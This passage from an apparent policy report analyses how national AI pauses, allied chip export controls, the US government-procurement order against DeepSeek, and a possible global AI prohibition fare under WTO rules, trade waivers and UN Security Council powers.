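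| Global prohibition | Nearly all, between members | Trade penalties and inspections in countries that stay out |

A national pause is the easiest option to defend, as long as it covers only work at home. WTO rules do not require a country to develop AI. The pause could also cover American companies' own training in foreign data centres, because governments may regulate their nationals abroad. Applying it to foreign subsidiaries would be harder to defend. If OpenAI trained a model through a company registered in the Gulf, that company would count as foreign, and its government could object as European governments did in 1982. Washington could still control the work by attaching conditions to chip exports, which the host government would have agreed to when it accepted the chips.

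The extraterritoriality objection to allied controls depends on whether the allies pass their own laws. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all license their own companies' exports, the United States no longer needs to apply its foreign direct product rule to them, and the dispute over sovereignty ends. China's trade complaint remains, because countries that jointly deny it chips discriminate as much as one country does. An alliance might even strengthen that complaint in practice, since the arbitration system could produce a final ruling against Europe or Japan.

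The American order against DeepSeek avoids most trade rules because it covers only what agencies buy. GATT and GATS largely exempt government purchasing, and China has not joined the separate WTO agreement that opens it to foreign suppliers. China's commerce ministry still called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against serious harm to Chinese interests, Zhang reports. A ban on private use of Chinese models would be much easier to challenge under trade rules, because it would single out models by origin. Europe's AI Act is easier to defend because it applies the same test to OpenAI and DeepSeek. A government that bans one of its own companies, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic, faces no trade objection at home, because WTO rules protect foreign companies.

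A global prohibition would remove these objections between its members. A country that had agreed to stop sales of large clusters would have little basis for suing another member for stopping them, and inspections that a country has consented to do not violate its sovereignty. Members would still have to settle whether the prohibition or a trade agreement prevailed if the two conflicted, which they could do with a clear sentence in the treaty.

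A treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it, so a WTO member that stayed out of a global prohibition could still challenge a refusal to sell it chips. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures against outsiders met no such challenge, but countries that wanted more certainty have asked the WTO for permission. In 2003 its members granted a waiver that let countries in the Kimberley Process, a scheme against diamonds that fund wars, refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside it. Three-quarters of WTO members can grant a waiver under the rules, although in practice they look for consensus. A widely supported prohibition could get one over a small country's objection, but would be unlikely to get one if China or America objected.

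The UN Security Council offers a stronger legal basis. GATT lets members do whatever the UN Charter requires to keep the peace, and the Council can bind countries that never signed a treaty. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI could make chip sanctions against a hold-out lawful and, unlike a trade waiver, give inspectors a right to enter. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could act only against a hold-out that none of the five wanted to protect.
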